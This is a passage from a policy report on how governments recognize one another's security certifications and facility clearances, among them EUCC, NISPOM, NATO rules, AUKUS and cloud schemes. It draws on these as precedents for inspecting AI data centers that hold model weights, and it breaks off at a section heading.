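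Members could accept more because they had standardized more of the evaluators' work. For each domain, they agreed on minimum requirements for laboratories and on how to score particular attacks. This addressed the weakness atsec identified in the worldwide arrangement. Agreement was feasible because only a few countries evaluated such products, and their experts met regularly.

The EU has since turned this system into law. Its certification scheme, the EUCC, has applied since February 27, 2025 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). It replaced the national schemes that covered the same products, although evaluations already under way had another year to finish. EU law now makes a French certificate valid in Portugal, even if Portuguese officials have never assessed the French certification body.

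The scheme's "substantial" level covers resistance to basic attackers, and its "high" level covers resistance to stronger ones. For the two strongest classes of attacker, a product normally has to belong to a technical domain or follow a listed profile, so that an agreed test method already exists. Otherwise the national authority must approve both the exception and the test method. Manufacturers cannot assess themselves at either level.

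Certification bodies that issue "high" certificates must undergo a peer assessment at least every five years, normally on site. The assessors read the body's procedures, visit laboratories and question evaluators about specific attack methods. If the body does not correct serious faults in time, a group of national authorities can publish a negative opinion along with the report. Publication puts pressure on a weak certifier and warns buyers. Aviation and medicines regulators usually handle such criticism more privately.

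If a laboratory or certification body breaks the rules, the national authority has to identify the certificates that may be affected. It can ask a different laboratory to repeat part of the work. The certification body then decides whether to keep or withdraw each certificate. Governments can therefore deal with a bad evaluator without discarding all of its past work.

Certificates normally last no more than five years and cover only products "strictly identical" to the one tested. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) clarified that minor changes need only a maintenance procedure, while major ones require a new evaluation. Several minor changes can add up to a major one, and looser security at the site where a company develops the product can count as major even if the product itself stays the same. An agreement on data centers would need a similar rule, because operators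 continually replace chips and revise their networks.

Recognition has become more complicated for countries outside the EU. European certificates still circulate worldwide. For example, the research project sec-certs lists two French certificates from spring 2026 that carry EUCC numbers and appear on the worldwide arrangement's website. But an American or Japanese certificate does not count as an EU certificate unless that country's government concludes a mutual recognition agreement with the EU.

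To qualify for an agreement, the country needs an independent public authority that can investigate and punish violations, an independent accreditation body, and procedures for handling vulnerabilities and complaints. An agreement on "high" certificates must also set up a joint system equivalent to peer assessment. These conditions are sensible, but they move the decision from technical agencies to the EU. In 2010 Britain's certification body could obtain high-level recognition by satisfying a few of its peers. Today the British government would first have to rebuild the certification scheme it closed in 2019, then negotiate with the EU.

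### Inspecting the places where chips are made

An attacker who steals a smart card's design, or alters it before production, may not need to attack the finished card. Higher-level evaluations therefore include visits to the sites where companies develop and manufacture the product, and other countries reuse the results. Among the precedents in aviation, medicines and IT security, these audits are the closest to a data-center security inspection that other countries recognize.

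The general evaluation method requires evaluators to check a site's security but sets no minimum standard. European certification bodies set one in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2020), a copy of which Japan's certification scheme also hosts. The EU adapted it for its own scheme in *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), published by its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A second version has applied since December 2025.

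The 2023 version covers eight subjects:

- keeping an inventory of sensitive information and material, and classifying it
- checks on staff before, during and after their employment
- fences, entrances, secure rooms and loading areas
- network security, backups, monitoring and the work of outside contractors
- control over who can log in, including from home
- security in developing and maintaining the site's own systems
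- reporting and handling incidents
- keeping the site secure through disruptions.

Each control has an objective that the company must achieve, policies it must adopt and measures it is expected to take. The company can replace a measure if it demonstrates to the evaluator that the alternative gives the same protection. This approach accommodates national law and unusual buildings more easily than the fixed conditions that the United States set for data centers in January 2025, such as server areas without windows. It also leaves more room for two evaluators to disagree.

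In applying these requirements, evaluators ask whether a highly capable attacker could steal the product's design or secretly change the product. For a security module, they must visit the sites where the company develops it, where workers do the final assembly and check incoming parts, and where the first keys are loaded. They can skip the factories that make its ordinary resistors and memory chips.

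The requirements follow the structure of ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security under which many data centers are certified. But a certificate is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to pass, so a site that has one still receives a visit.

The auditors record their findings in a Site Technical Audit Report. According to ENISA's *Star Methodology* (2025), the report contains what another laboratory or certification body needs to reuse the findings, including for other companies' products. Suppose a factory in Taiwan packages chips for three European manufacturers. A laboratory working under the Dutch scheme audits the factory for one of them. When the second manufacturer seeks a French certificate and the third a German one, their laboratories can start from the Dutch report instead of repeating the whole visit.

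For more than a decade this system rested on an informal understanding among the Dutch, French, German and Spanish certification bodies. It was never part of the official SOG-IS scheme, according to TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*, and manufacturers feared that it would end when the EU scheme took over. TrustCB, a company that sells site certification and so benefits from reassuring manufacturers, reports that the main bodies agreed to continue. The law now supports its account, since the European Commission added the document on reusing site audits to the official list for both technical domains in December 2025.

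Under the EU rules, a laboratory "may" reuse earlier results if they meet the requirements and it has confirmed that they are authentic. This is reliance, because each laboratory still judges whether an audit covers what is needed for the product it is evaluating. Reuse still saves a lot for a factory that would otherwise have to host a new audit team for every customer.

The Taiwanese government has no role in the example. The auditors can enter because the manufacturer wants a certificate and the factory wants the manufacturer's business. Allied governments then rely on a laboratory that one of them supervises, even though the site is in a third country. This suggests an alternative to host-state inspections of AI data centers, in which approved laboratories could audit the sites under a common standard and the allies could assess the laboratories. The operator would have to want the certificate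 enough to let the auditors in, because a laboratory would have no power to search a site whose owner refused.

A data center also differs in having tenants, whose staff and software the operator does not fully control. Site auditors check whether a site protects one known product and do not look for undeclared activity, so their methods would help much more with security inspections than with safety inspections.

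### ROCA

In 2017 researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered that chips from the German company Infineon produced weak encryption keys. They named the flaw ROCA. Some of the chips were certified at EAL5+, and their evaluators had also examined the software library that generated the keys.

The flaw affected RSA, a common encryption method in which the private key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Finding suitable primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library used a shortcut. It constructed each prime p in the form

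p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed number, the product of the first 126 primes for a 2,048-bit key, and only k and a vary. Each prime in such a key is 1,024 bits long, but M takes up about 970 of them. The primes therefore had roughly 300 bits of randomness instead of about a thousand. That is still too many to guess one by one, but the known structure let the researchers use a much faster mathematical method. It also left a mark on the public key, so anyone could recognize a vulnerable key almost instantly.

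The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost at most $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing, and breaking a 1,024-bit key less than $100. An attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the card.

In Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, about 750,000 identity cards contained the flawed chip. Citizens use these cards to log in to public services and sign contracts. The researchers told Infineon about the flaw at the beginning of February 2017. The Estonian authorities learned of it from researchers on August 30, almost seven months later. On November 3 the government suspended the digital certificates on the affected cards until their holders updated them. Slovakia and Spain also had to revoke certificates on identity cards.

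Estonia was fortunate that it could switch its cards to another encryption method through a remote update. Withdrawing Infineon's Common Criteria certificate would not have repaired the cards. A government that relies on a foreign certificate therefore needs a way to repair or replace the products it has bought, as well as a right to stop recognizing the certificate.

Mutual recognition also requires prompt warning when a certified product proves flawed. Card makers build on certified chips, and the card's evaluators can accept the chip's results as given. Because the card may be used in many countries, one mistake can affect several certificates and governments. Estonia relied on a chip certified this way, and the warning about its flaw arrived much more slowly than the assurance from its certification had.

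The EU scheme now requires a company that learns of a possible vulnerability to analyze it and inform the holders of any certificates that depend on its own. If the flaw probably affects the certificate, the company must send an analysis to the certification body or the national authority without undue delay. The national authority shares the relevant information with its counterparts in other member states, but the certification body leaves out details of how to exploit the flaw. If the company cannot repair a significant flaw, it loses the certificate. These duties would probably have shortened Estonia's wait, though "without undue delay" is open to interpretation. They do not apply in most countries in the worldwide arrangement.

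### EUCLEAK

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, disclosed the next major flaw in an Infineon library. His attack, which NinjaLab called EUCLEAK, could extract the private key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to online accounts. The weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of attack testing.

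The device signs each login with ECDSA, a signature method that needs a new secret number every time. The time Infineon's library took to process this number varied slightly with its value, so Roche could work out the number by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions during a signature. The private key is then (s × t − h) / r, calculated modulo a known number, where t is the secret number, h is the hash of the message and (r, s) is the signature.

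An attacker has to get hold of the device, open its casing and take measurements for a few minutes, using about $11,000 of equipment and considerable skill. Similar Infineon chips are in passports and other products, but NinjaLab had not tested the attack on them.

The 80 evaluations should not be counted as 80 independent chances to find the flaw. If each had had even a 5 percent independent chance of finding it, the probability that all 80 would miss it would have been less than 2 percent. Either the tests were almost incapable of detecting this flaw or the evaluations were closely related. Both explanations are plausible. Laboratories followed the same methods and could reuse earlier results, so later evaluators had little reason to re-examine a part of the library that others had already passed.

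European governments could recognize one another's high-level certificates because their laboratories tested products in similar ways, but this also made the laboratories more likely to all miss the same flaw. If Portuguese, British and American data-center inspectors used one checklist that omitted a certain kind of remote connection, sending all three teams to Sines would not help much to detect such a connection.

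### The case for recognition despite these failures

Defenders of the system point out that a certificate records that competent people examined a stated version of a product, against stated threats, with the methods of the time, and that it has never guaranteed a product without flaws. Infineon made a similar argument about ROCA, noting that the German authorities had certified the function and that nobody had known of a mathematical weakness. On EUCLEAK, NinjaLab itself advised that logging in with a vulnerable YubiKey was still safer than logging in without a hardware key.

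Recognition also did not cause the flaws. Without it, some governments would have repeated the same tests and probably missed the same weaknesses, while smaller ones would have bought the chips with no evaluation of their own. Outsiders also cannot count the flaws that laboratories found and manufacturers fixed before certification, so the known failures are an incomplete measure of how well the system works.

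These are good arguments for keeping the certificates, but they are less convincing for the highest levels. Evaluators at those levels are supposed to consider attackers with specialist skills, laboratory equipment and physical possession of the chip, which are the resources EUCLEAK required. The arguments are also weaker where a government relies on the certificate alone. Independent researchers found both flaws, and they were free to investigate questions that the official test methods did not cover. Governments that accept one another's certificates could fund more of this work at fairly low cost, for example by having a different laboratory examine a few widely used products each year using methods it chooses itself.

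Certification can also slow repairs. When NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, Infineon had already corrected its library, but to the researchers' knowledge the new version had not yet passed its evaluation. Under the EU scheme, a company whose certificate covers its update process can distribute a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still evaluating it, but must send the patch to the laboratory within five working days. This would not have helped owners of the affected YubiKeys, because the firmware cannot be updated.

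## Security clearances for private facilities between allies

A company that builds radars or writes software for an intelligence service needs classified information on its own premises, so a government examines the company and the site and, if satisfied, grants a facility security clearance. Allies accept these clearances from one another. Unlike a Common Criteria certificate, which covers one version of a product, a clearance covers a working site whose owners, staff and computers can change soon after it is granted.

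### How the United States clears a site

The American rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020). Five agencies apply them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does so for the Defense Department.

A company cannot apply for its own clearance and must be sponsored by a government agency or a contractor that already has one. The company must also need classified information for the work of the US or a foreign government. According to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, it must be organized under American law, be located on American territory and have a record of honest business dealings. DCSA's *The Facility Clearance Process* (2024) reports that the agency receives nearly 2,300 sponsorship requests a year, rejects half of them and issues about 1,200 clearances.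 It also rejects more than 70 percent of the document packages that companies submit, so many successful companies presumably had to correct and resubmit theirs.

The agency first looks at who owns and influences the company. It considers, among other things, whether a foreign investor can appoint directors, how much espionage the investor's government conducts against the United States, and how sensitive the information is. Foreign ownership does not rule out a clearance, but the owner may have to give up some control.

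| Measure | When the agency may use it | What the foreign owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes for a board seat | Its shares, while the board certifies each year that the owner cannot reach classified information |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Its seat, alongside at least one outside director who is a cleared US citizen |
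| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | A minority of board seats, though the company may need special approval to see the most sensitive information |
| Voting trust or proxy agreement | The owner controls the company | The financial benefits and a veto over a few decisions, such as selling the company, while cleared US citizens vote its shares |

The company may also have to submit a network diagram showing which systems it shares with its foreign parent, including those for remote administration and maintenance. An inspector at an AI data center would want the same diagram, because the parent company's engineers could reach the model weights from another country.

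The senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need personal clearances. So does every employee who will see classified information, and with rare exceptions they must be US citizens. A foreigner with unusual and urgently needed skills can get limited access, but not to top secret or intelligence information.

A company with permission to see secrets can store them at a site only if the agency separately approves the site's physical protection. Small items go into government-approved safes or vaults. Material that is too large for a safe, or that staff must keep in use, can go in a "closed area", a protected room or section of a building. A hall of AI servers would have to be a closed area.

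Computer systems need their own approval before they can process classified information. The company chooses security controls based on the harm a breach would do, tests them and submits the results to the agency, which decides whether to approve the system. Unless a contract requires more, the default is moderate protection for confidentiality and low protection for integrity and availability. In January 2025, BIS wanted the highest rating on all three for model weights. A site that met only the default would protect a model better against copying than against tampering.

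The agency continues to review a company after granting it a clearance. eCFR's *Procedures* lets the agency decide how often to visit and what to examine. It usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced, and it can inspect any area under the company's control. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify in writing that it has corrected any problems.

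Between reviews, the agency depends on the company's own reports. A company must report a change of ownership, new senior managers, suspicious approaches to its staff, and any change in its ability to store secrets. A defense contractor that suffers a cyber incident on a classified system must report it immediately and, on request, let Defense Department staff examine its equipment. These duties would suit data centers, whose hardware and contractors can change between inspections.

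If problems emerge, the agency can invalidate the clearance. The company then cannot win new classified contracts, but it may continue existing work if its government customer agrees. If the company cannot or will not protect the information, the agency can revoke the clearance, and the company must return the material or dispose of it as instructed.

American agencies must also accept one another's clearances. Once one agency has cleared a company, another normally may not repeat the process, and contractors are supposed to report duplicate reviews to a federal oversight office. Repeat inspections were evidently a big enough problem within a single government to require a rule against them.

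### A contract with a British company

An ally's clearance depends on a bilateral security agreement, in which each government promises to give the other's classified information substantially the same protection as its own. The agreement restricts how the recipient may use the information and bars the recipient from passing it to a third country without permission. With some partners, the United States also has an industrial security agreement that sets out procedures for companies. Some governments want their agreements kept confidential, so the United States does not publish a full list of partners. Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly which countries that host data centers already have an agreement.

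Such an agreement doesn't require either government to share anything. The Defense Department's school for security cooperation teaches officials to ask, before they consider a transfer, whether giving access is in the best interest of the United States and whether the recipient can and will protect the information (DSCU, 2024). A British clearance helps answer only the second question.

Suppose a cleared American company wants a British firm to run part of a classified computing project at a site in England. It first needs an export authorization and US government permission to disclose the information. Its security officer then fills in a standard form with the British site's name and address, the level of clearance required and the contract number, and sends it to DCSA. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the request must go from government to government,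 so the American company cannot just accept a certificate from the British firm.

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's Industry Security Assurance Centre clears sites for defense contracts and keeps the database of clearances, according to the ministry's *MOD Facility Security Clearance Policy and Guidance* (2024). Each clearance covers a particular site, so a large contractor may have several. The UK government's *Industrial Security departmental responsibilities* (2018) requires a clearance for any company premises that hold British government secrets, or an international partner's information at the confidential level or above.

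The British authority replies on the same form. The version in the French defence ministry's *Facility Security Clearance Information Sheet* (2022) allows five working days for a reply. The authority ticks boxes to show whether the site has a clearance and up to what level, and whether it can store classified material and has approved computer systems. It adds an expiry date and promises to tell the other government if the clearance ends early or the details change.

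The American government receives a single page of ticked boxes, with no inspection report or list of weaknesses. That page can allow military secrets to be shared, whereas the FDA found a three-page report on a medicine factory too thin to use. One reason for the difference may be that each government has information in the other's territory, so both have something to lose.

The contract then requires the British firm to protect the information as the United States would, share it only with permission, and put similar terms into its own subcontracts. The material travels through government channels, and the firm reports any loss to the British authorities. DCSA requires the American company to have the firm's clearance verified again every year, so the arrangement does not depend entirely on a warning from Britain.

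A contract with a Japanese company would follow the same American procedure, with Japan's security authority providing the assurance. Britain and the United States also share NATO's rules, but Japan is not a member, so a contract there would rely more on the bilateral agreement.

This is mutual recognition of the site, because the United States accepts the British finding without inspecting the building. The United States still decides case by case which secrets to send there. Allies could divide the decision about a data center the same way, with the host certifying the site and the accepting state deciding which models a company may store there.

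### NATO's rules and the common form

NATO's *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015) sets binding minimum standards for clearing companies that handle the alliance's classified information. Each member clears the sites under its own jurisdiction. The member must assess the company's integrity, the clearances of its owners and managers, foreign influence over it, and its security arrangements. The member must also have a legal right to inspect. Members can add requirements, and some require a clearance even for "NATO Restricted" information, the lowest classified level, although the alliance does not.

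A Portuguese clearance can qualify a site in Portugal for a NATO contract. The body awarding the contract must confirm the clearance with the Portuguese authority before releasing anything at the confidential level or above. If Portugal changes or withdraws the clearance, it must notify "at once" every authority that received its assurance, and the contract must allow the customer to terminate it.

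The directive also covers mixed workforces. If Portuguese officials learned something damaging about a German engineer at the site, they would have to inform the German authorities immediately so that Germany could reconsider the engineer's clearance. The same rule would help at data centers, where operators hire from many countries and the host may know little about a foreign employee's past.

For a contract with a company from a non-member country, such as Japan, NATO needs a security agreement with that country. Without one, a NATO member that has its own agreement with the country can sponsor the contract, but it must get the country's government to promise protection in writing.

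The standard form came from the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group (MISWG), in which national security authorities develop common procedures. The full group meets once a year, and smaller groups work on subjects such as visits, transport, foreign ownership and cybersecurity, according to the Swiss government page *Multinational Industrial Security Working Group* (SEPOS, 2023). The group also wrote model security instructions for joint projects. MISWG (1989) recommends using them to reconcile differences between national policies, so that everyone on a project follows the same procedures.

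The instructions in MISWG's *Facility Security Clearance Information Sheet* (1991) made the expiry date compulsory, although they said that countries validated clearances differently. They also said that a government might not always hear about smaller changes, such as a new security officer. They advised authorities to contact each other separately about computer systems, because a yes or no was generally "insufficient" and the details were often classified. The current form nevertheless has a yes-or-no box for approved computer systems, with a space for the level. That may be enough for a factory with a few secure terminals, but in an AI data center the computers are most of what an inspector has to judge, so allies would need to exchange much more than the form allows.

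### The AUKUS test of comparability

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. American arms-export rules (ITAR) used to require licenses for much of the defense trade among the three. In the defense act for fiscal year 2024, Congress ordered an exemption for most of this trade, provided the partners' export controls proved comparable to America's (Mondaq, *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade*). The partners also had to offer the United States a comparable exemption from their own controls, according to a State Department release reposted by Publicnow (2024).

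The State Department announced on August 15, 2024 that both countries had met the test, three and a half months after it had proposed the exemption. Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* describes what they had changed:

- Australia introduced controls on re-exports, on services connected with controlled technology, and on "deemed exports", which occur when someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner without sending it abroad.
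- Britain began to require companies that handle ITAR-controlled items to get government approval before releasing them to any foreign entity, even one inside Britain.

The United States asked its partners for comparable, not identical, controls, but they still had to move their laws toward the American model. Requiring equivalence can therefore lead to considerable harmonization, with the side that wants access making most of the changes. If Washington applied a similar test to data centers, it might ask Portugal to control which foreign nationals, including those who live and work in Portugal, can access American model weights at Sines.

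Companies in Britain and Australia can use the exemption only if their own government has approved them and the State Department has listed them as authorized users. Items on the US Excluded Technology List still need licenses. According to PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*, the State Department estimated that the list would exclude about 18 percent of license requests for the two countries, and it will review the list every year for the first five years. For trade outside the exemption, Congress ordered a faster licensing process that also covers Canada.

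The State Department's rule on the AUKUS defense trade exemption became final on December 30, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026). After questions from the public, the department confirmed that British and Australian national government departments do not need to be listed as authorized users. It also added an exemption for transfers that support the three countries' armed forces, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*.

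The AUKUS finding concerned export-control systems, so it is weaker evidence about inspections. A government can check an ally's laws by reading them, but to learn whether the ally's inspectors would notice an unauthorized network connection, it would have to watch them work, as aviation and medicines regulators do. The finding does show that the United States will remove licensing requirements for two of its closest allies if it can choose the companies and exclude the most sensitive technology. Advanced model weights would be an obvious candidate for a similar exclusion.

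### How well clearances would fit AI data centers

Of the precedents so far, clearances deal with the loss most like the theft of model weights, because a government cannot take back a secret once a foreign spy service has it. The system therefore focuses mostly on prevention. It also covers insiders and hidden owners, which building inspections can easily miss.

The classified information that facility clearances protect belongs to governments or comes under their control through a contract. A government can decide who sees it and can end a contractor's work by taking it back. The weights of a commercial model belong to a company, which can ordinarily store them where it likes unless export controls or a contract prevent it. An AI company could not obtain an American clearance just to protect its own weights, because no government would need it to have access to classified information. If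 a government bought a classified AI service, it could sponsor the sites that ran it for clearance, but the company's commercial data centers would remain outside the clearance system.

The rules for storing American classified information abroad would be a further obstacle. A US contractor's employees may store it at a foreign site only if the US government controls the site, as it does an embassy or a military base. A contractor's foreign subsidiary may hold it only after the United States has transferred it to the host government through official channels. If the same rules applied to weights at Sines, Microsoft would need either a hall under American government control or a formal transfer of the weights to Portugal. Few AI companies would welcome the second option, which would give the weights to a government that might itself want to use them.

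Staffing would be difficult too. An operator such as Nscale may have engineers of many nationalities who manage equipment remotely from several countries. Under rules like the American ones, most of the foreign engineers could not work on the protected systems. That would reduce the risk from insiders, but it could leave a site without enough people to run it.

BIS borrowed ownership checks from Part 117 for its January 2025 data-center conditions but narrowed them to cover only influence from arms-embargoed countries and Macau. An American contractor with a British parent has to address that ownership before it can get a clearance, but Nscale's British ownership would not have counted against it under the BIS conditions. The conditions also did not involve a government sponsor or classified information. BIS never enforced them, but they show that a state can extend clearance methods to private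 AI assets by making compliance a condition of buying chips.

The trust between governments that supports these clearances would be harder to reproduce for AI inspections. Security authorities that accept a one-page assurance have often worked together for decades, and their intelligence services may warn each other about a suspect company or employee. Many countries that could host large data centers lack such close ties with the United States. Even close ties may not extend to AI, as Portugal's exclusion from the inner group of January 2025 suggests.

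## Data-center security certificates and their gaps for AI

Most commercial data centers hold no classified information and cannot get a facility clearance, so their operators usually offer customers certificates or audit reports as evidence of security. Several governments run their own schemes for the cloud services they buy, and private certifiers issue a certificate that companies in most countries accept. Assessors visit buildings, read records and test controls, so allies could use a good deal of existing inspection work. But the assessors' checklists come from ordinary cloud computing, and AI training sites differ in ways that would make theft easier.

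### Seven government schemes

The United States created FedRAMP in 2011 so that federal agencies would not each have to examine the same cloud service from scratch. An accredited private assessor checks the service against controls from the NIST 800-53 catalog, about 400 of them at the High level. A federal agency then decides whether to authorize it. The provider submits regular vulnerability scans and undergoes a new assessment every year. Since 2022, American law has required other agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate unless they can show a need for more.

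That presumption does not extend to other countries. Allied governments have built their own schemes, and a foreign certificate does not normally replace approval under any of the seven listed below.

| Scheme | Who checks | Against what | Use of foreign certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP (United States) | Accredited private assessors, then a federal agency | NIST 800-53 | No substitute |
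| C5 (Germany) | Public accountants | A criteria catalog from BSI, the cybersecurity agency | No substitute, but accountants can reuse evidence |
| SecNumCloud (France) | Approved evaluators, then ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency | ANSSI's requirements, including limits on non-European ownership | No substitute |
| ISMAP (Japan) | Registered audit firms, then a government committee | Criteria drawn from ISO standards and NIST 800-53 | No substitute, though much of the evidence overlaps |
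| IRAP (Australia) | Assessors endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate, then each agency | The government's Information Security Manual | No substitute |
| Hosting Certification Framework (Australia) | The Department of Home Affairs | Ownership, control and supply chain of hosting companies | No substitute |
| CSAP (South Korea) | The Korea Internet & Security Agency | Korean cloud security criteria, including storage in Korea | No substitute |

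Germany's C5 scheme leaves the most to private assessors. BSI writes the criteria but does not approve the accountants' reports, which go to the provider and its customers. A "type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a "type 2" report covers whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. A foreign government would learn more from a type 2 report than it could from one visit. Providers must also explain where they process data and which authorities could demand it. An American official reading a report on a German site would therefore learn something about the German government's own access to data, which German inspectors might leave out.

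Australia used to publish a list of certified cloud services but dropped it in 2020. An IRAP assessor now writes a report, and each agency decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Here, bodies of the same government rely on one another. The separate hosting framework covers who owns the company and whether that ownership could change, which an inspector cannot see in the server hall.

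South Korea opened its market to foreign providers without recognizing any foreign certificate. It had required them to keep government systems physically separate from those of other customers, which the large American companies were unwilling to do. In 2023 it created a lower tier for less sensitive systems, where separation by software is enough. Microsoft became the first foreign company to qualify in December 2024, after passing a Korean assessment.

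### The private route across borders

To get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a company lists its information-security risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and hires a certification body to audit the result. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

A Portuguese operator can hire a British certifier and show the certificate to a customer in Japan. The customer accepts it because Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, has examined the certifier, and accreditation bodies from other countries have examined UKAS. The system relies on these peer evaluations, without any treaty between governments.

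Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum ran the worldwide recognition arrangements for certification bodies, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation ran those for laboratories and inspection bodies. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) combined their work on January 1, 2026 and launched its own recognition arrangement. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* states the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

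The remit of the new Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated includes inspection bodies as well as certifiers and laboratories, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) page of the same name. Allies could therefore use this existing system to have accreditation bodies assess data-center inspectorates. They would still have to write the standard, because accreditation shows that inspectors are competent to apply a set of requirements, not that the requirements are strict enough.

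The weakness of the ISO certificate is that the company sets many of its terms. The company chooses which sites and systems the audit covers, so an operator could include its offices and customer portal but leave out the network that controls its AI servers. The standard lists 93 reference controls, but a company may exclude any of them with a written justification. The company also sets its own tolerance for risk. Two data centers with the same certificate can therefore have very different defenses, even if both certifiers did their work properly.

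### Why governments keep their own schemes

A government that buys cloud services usually wants a fixed minimum level of security, which its own scheme provides. It also wants more information than a certificate contains. FedRAMP assessors describe in detail the faults they found, and the provider must report incidents afterward. An agency can also withdraw its authorization, but if a private certifier issued the certificate, the agency can only complain to the certifier.

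These are good reasons to add requirements to an ISO audit, but weaker reasons to repeat the parts that overlap. Japan took much of its checklist from the ISO standards, and German accountants can already use work done for other audits. Allies could list only the differences between their schemes and have one assessor check both sets of requirements, as American and European aviation authorities do for repair stations. A shared list would probably remove most of the duplicated work on fences, backups and passwords.

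Ownership and foreign law are harder to put on such a list. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider under their jurisdiction to hand over data it stores abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not rule out having to give French data to the US government without French approval. Better physical security would not remove that risk, so France limits non-European shareholdings under SecNumCloud. Services that use American technology can still qualify if a European company controls them. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defense company Thales that runs Google's cloud software, qualified in December 2025.

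Critics say such rules protect domestic suppliers, and they have a point, since excluding the largest foreign companies helps local ones. But the legal risk is also real.

### The European cloud certificate

The EU has spent seven years trying to replace its members' national cloud certification schemes with a single one. At the end of 2019, the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for a draft. The first version was mostly technical, but later drafts reserved the highest certification level for providers beyond the reach of foreign governments' laws. France favored this restriction, while the Netherlands and others opposed it.

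Negotiators dropped an early proposal that would have made non-EU cloud companies form joint ventures with European ones, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers drop sovereignty requirements for cyber security labeling scheme*. Dropping it did not produce an agreement. In *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification* (2025), Eurosmart, a digital-security industry association, still called for a "High+" level and a change in the law to allow it. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026) describes member states as divided over whether a cloud certificate should cover strategic risks.

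In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would limit certification to technical criteria and exclude sovereignty requirements as far as possible, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions answers* predicts that work on the cloud certificate will now resume. The revision would also normally give ENISA one year to draft a new scheme. The Common Criteria scheme took 57 months from initiation to adoption, according to Taylor Wessing, a law firm.

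Sovereignty went into a second law. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, argues that certification is unsuited to concerns that go beyond technical matters. It would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) sets out the requirements, some of which are:

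- Level 1: infrastructure and customer data stay in the EU, and a foreign-controlled provider guarantees that it does not have to report unexploited vulnerabilities to a foreign government.
- Level 2: operating staff are in the EU too, the provider has an EU cloud certificate, and it takes measures against foreign access to data and against exposure to foreign sanctions or trade controls.
- Level 3: the provider is European-owned and European-controlled, unless the Commission has recognized its home country.
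- Level 4: the provider has no foreign controller, with no exceptions, and holds a certificate at the "high" level or above. It also shows that no foreign entity effectively controls the development of its software.

The second level depends on a certificate that the EU had not yet adopted when the Commission published the proposal. Adoption had been on hold pending a separate political decision on sovereignty. If the new law stalls, adoption of the certificate may also be delayed.

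Level 2 could also conflict with the American approach to data centers, because a site that accepts US export conditions in return for chips exposes itself to a foreign trade-control regime. Even level 1 could cause trouble if an American inspection agreement required an operator to tell the US government about unrepaired weaknesses. The levels apply mainly to services for public bodies, so Microsoft could train a commercial model at Sines without meeting any of them, but operators like to sell the same halls to both public and commercial customers.

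As a British company, Nscale could reach level 3 only through the exception. The Commission would have to find, among other things, that Britain has an EU decision approving its data protection, cannot force cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their services, and keeps its market open to EU companies. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the Commission could name eligible countries in an implementing act. The Commission would be judging a country's laws, much as the United States did with its AUKUS partners, and no inspector would have to visit a British data center. The United States would have difficulty meeting the condition on disruption, because its export controls can be used to cut off a service.

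The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act was still going through the legislature in late 2026. On November 11, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament wanted the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies. A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) noted that several European stakeholders supported the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory. Warso and Irion (2026) also object to the proposal in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, but they expect it to preserve the status quo, partly because it uses the tools of information-security regulation to address dependence on foreign providers.

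Allies negotiating over AI data centers could separate technical questions from legal ones, as the Commission did. Technical inspectors can agree on whether a management network is isolated, but they cannot settle whether one government trusts another's courts. If a treaty required them to certify both, the legal dispute would probably delay certification of the technical points they agree on.

### What the EU and the United States promised in 2025

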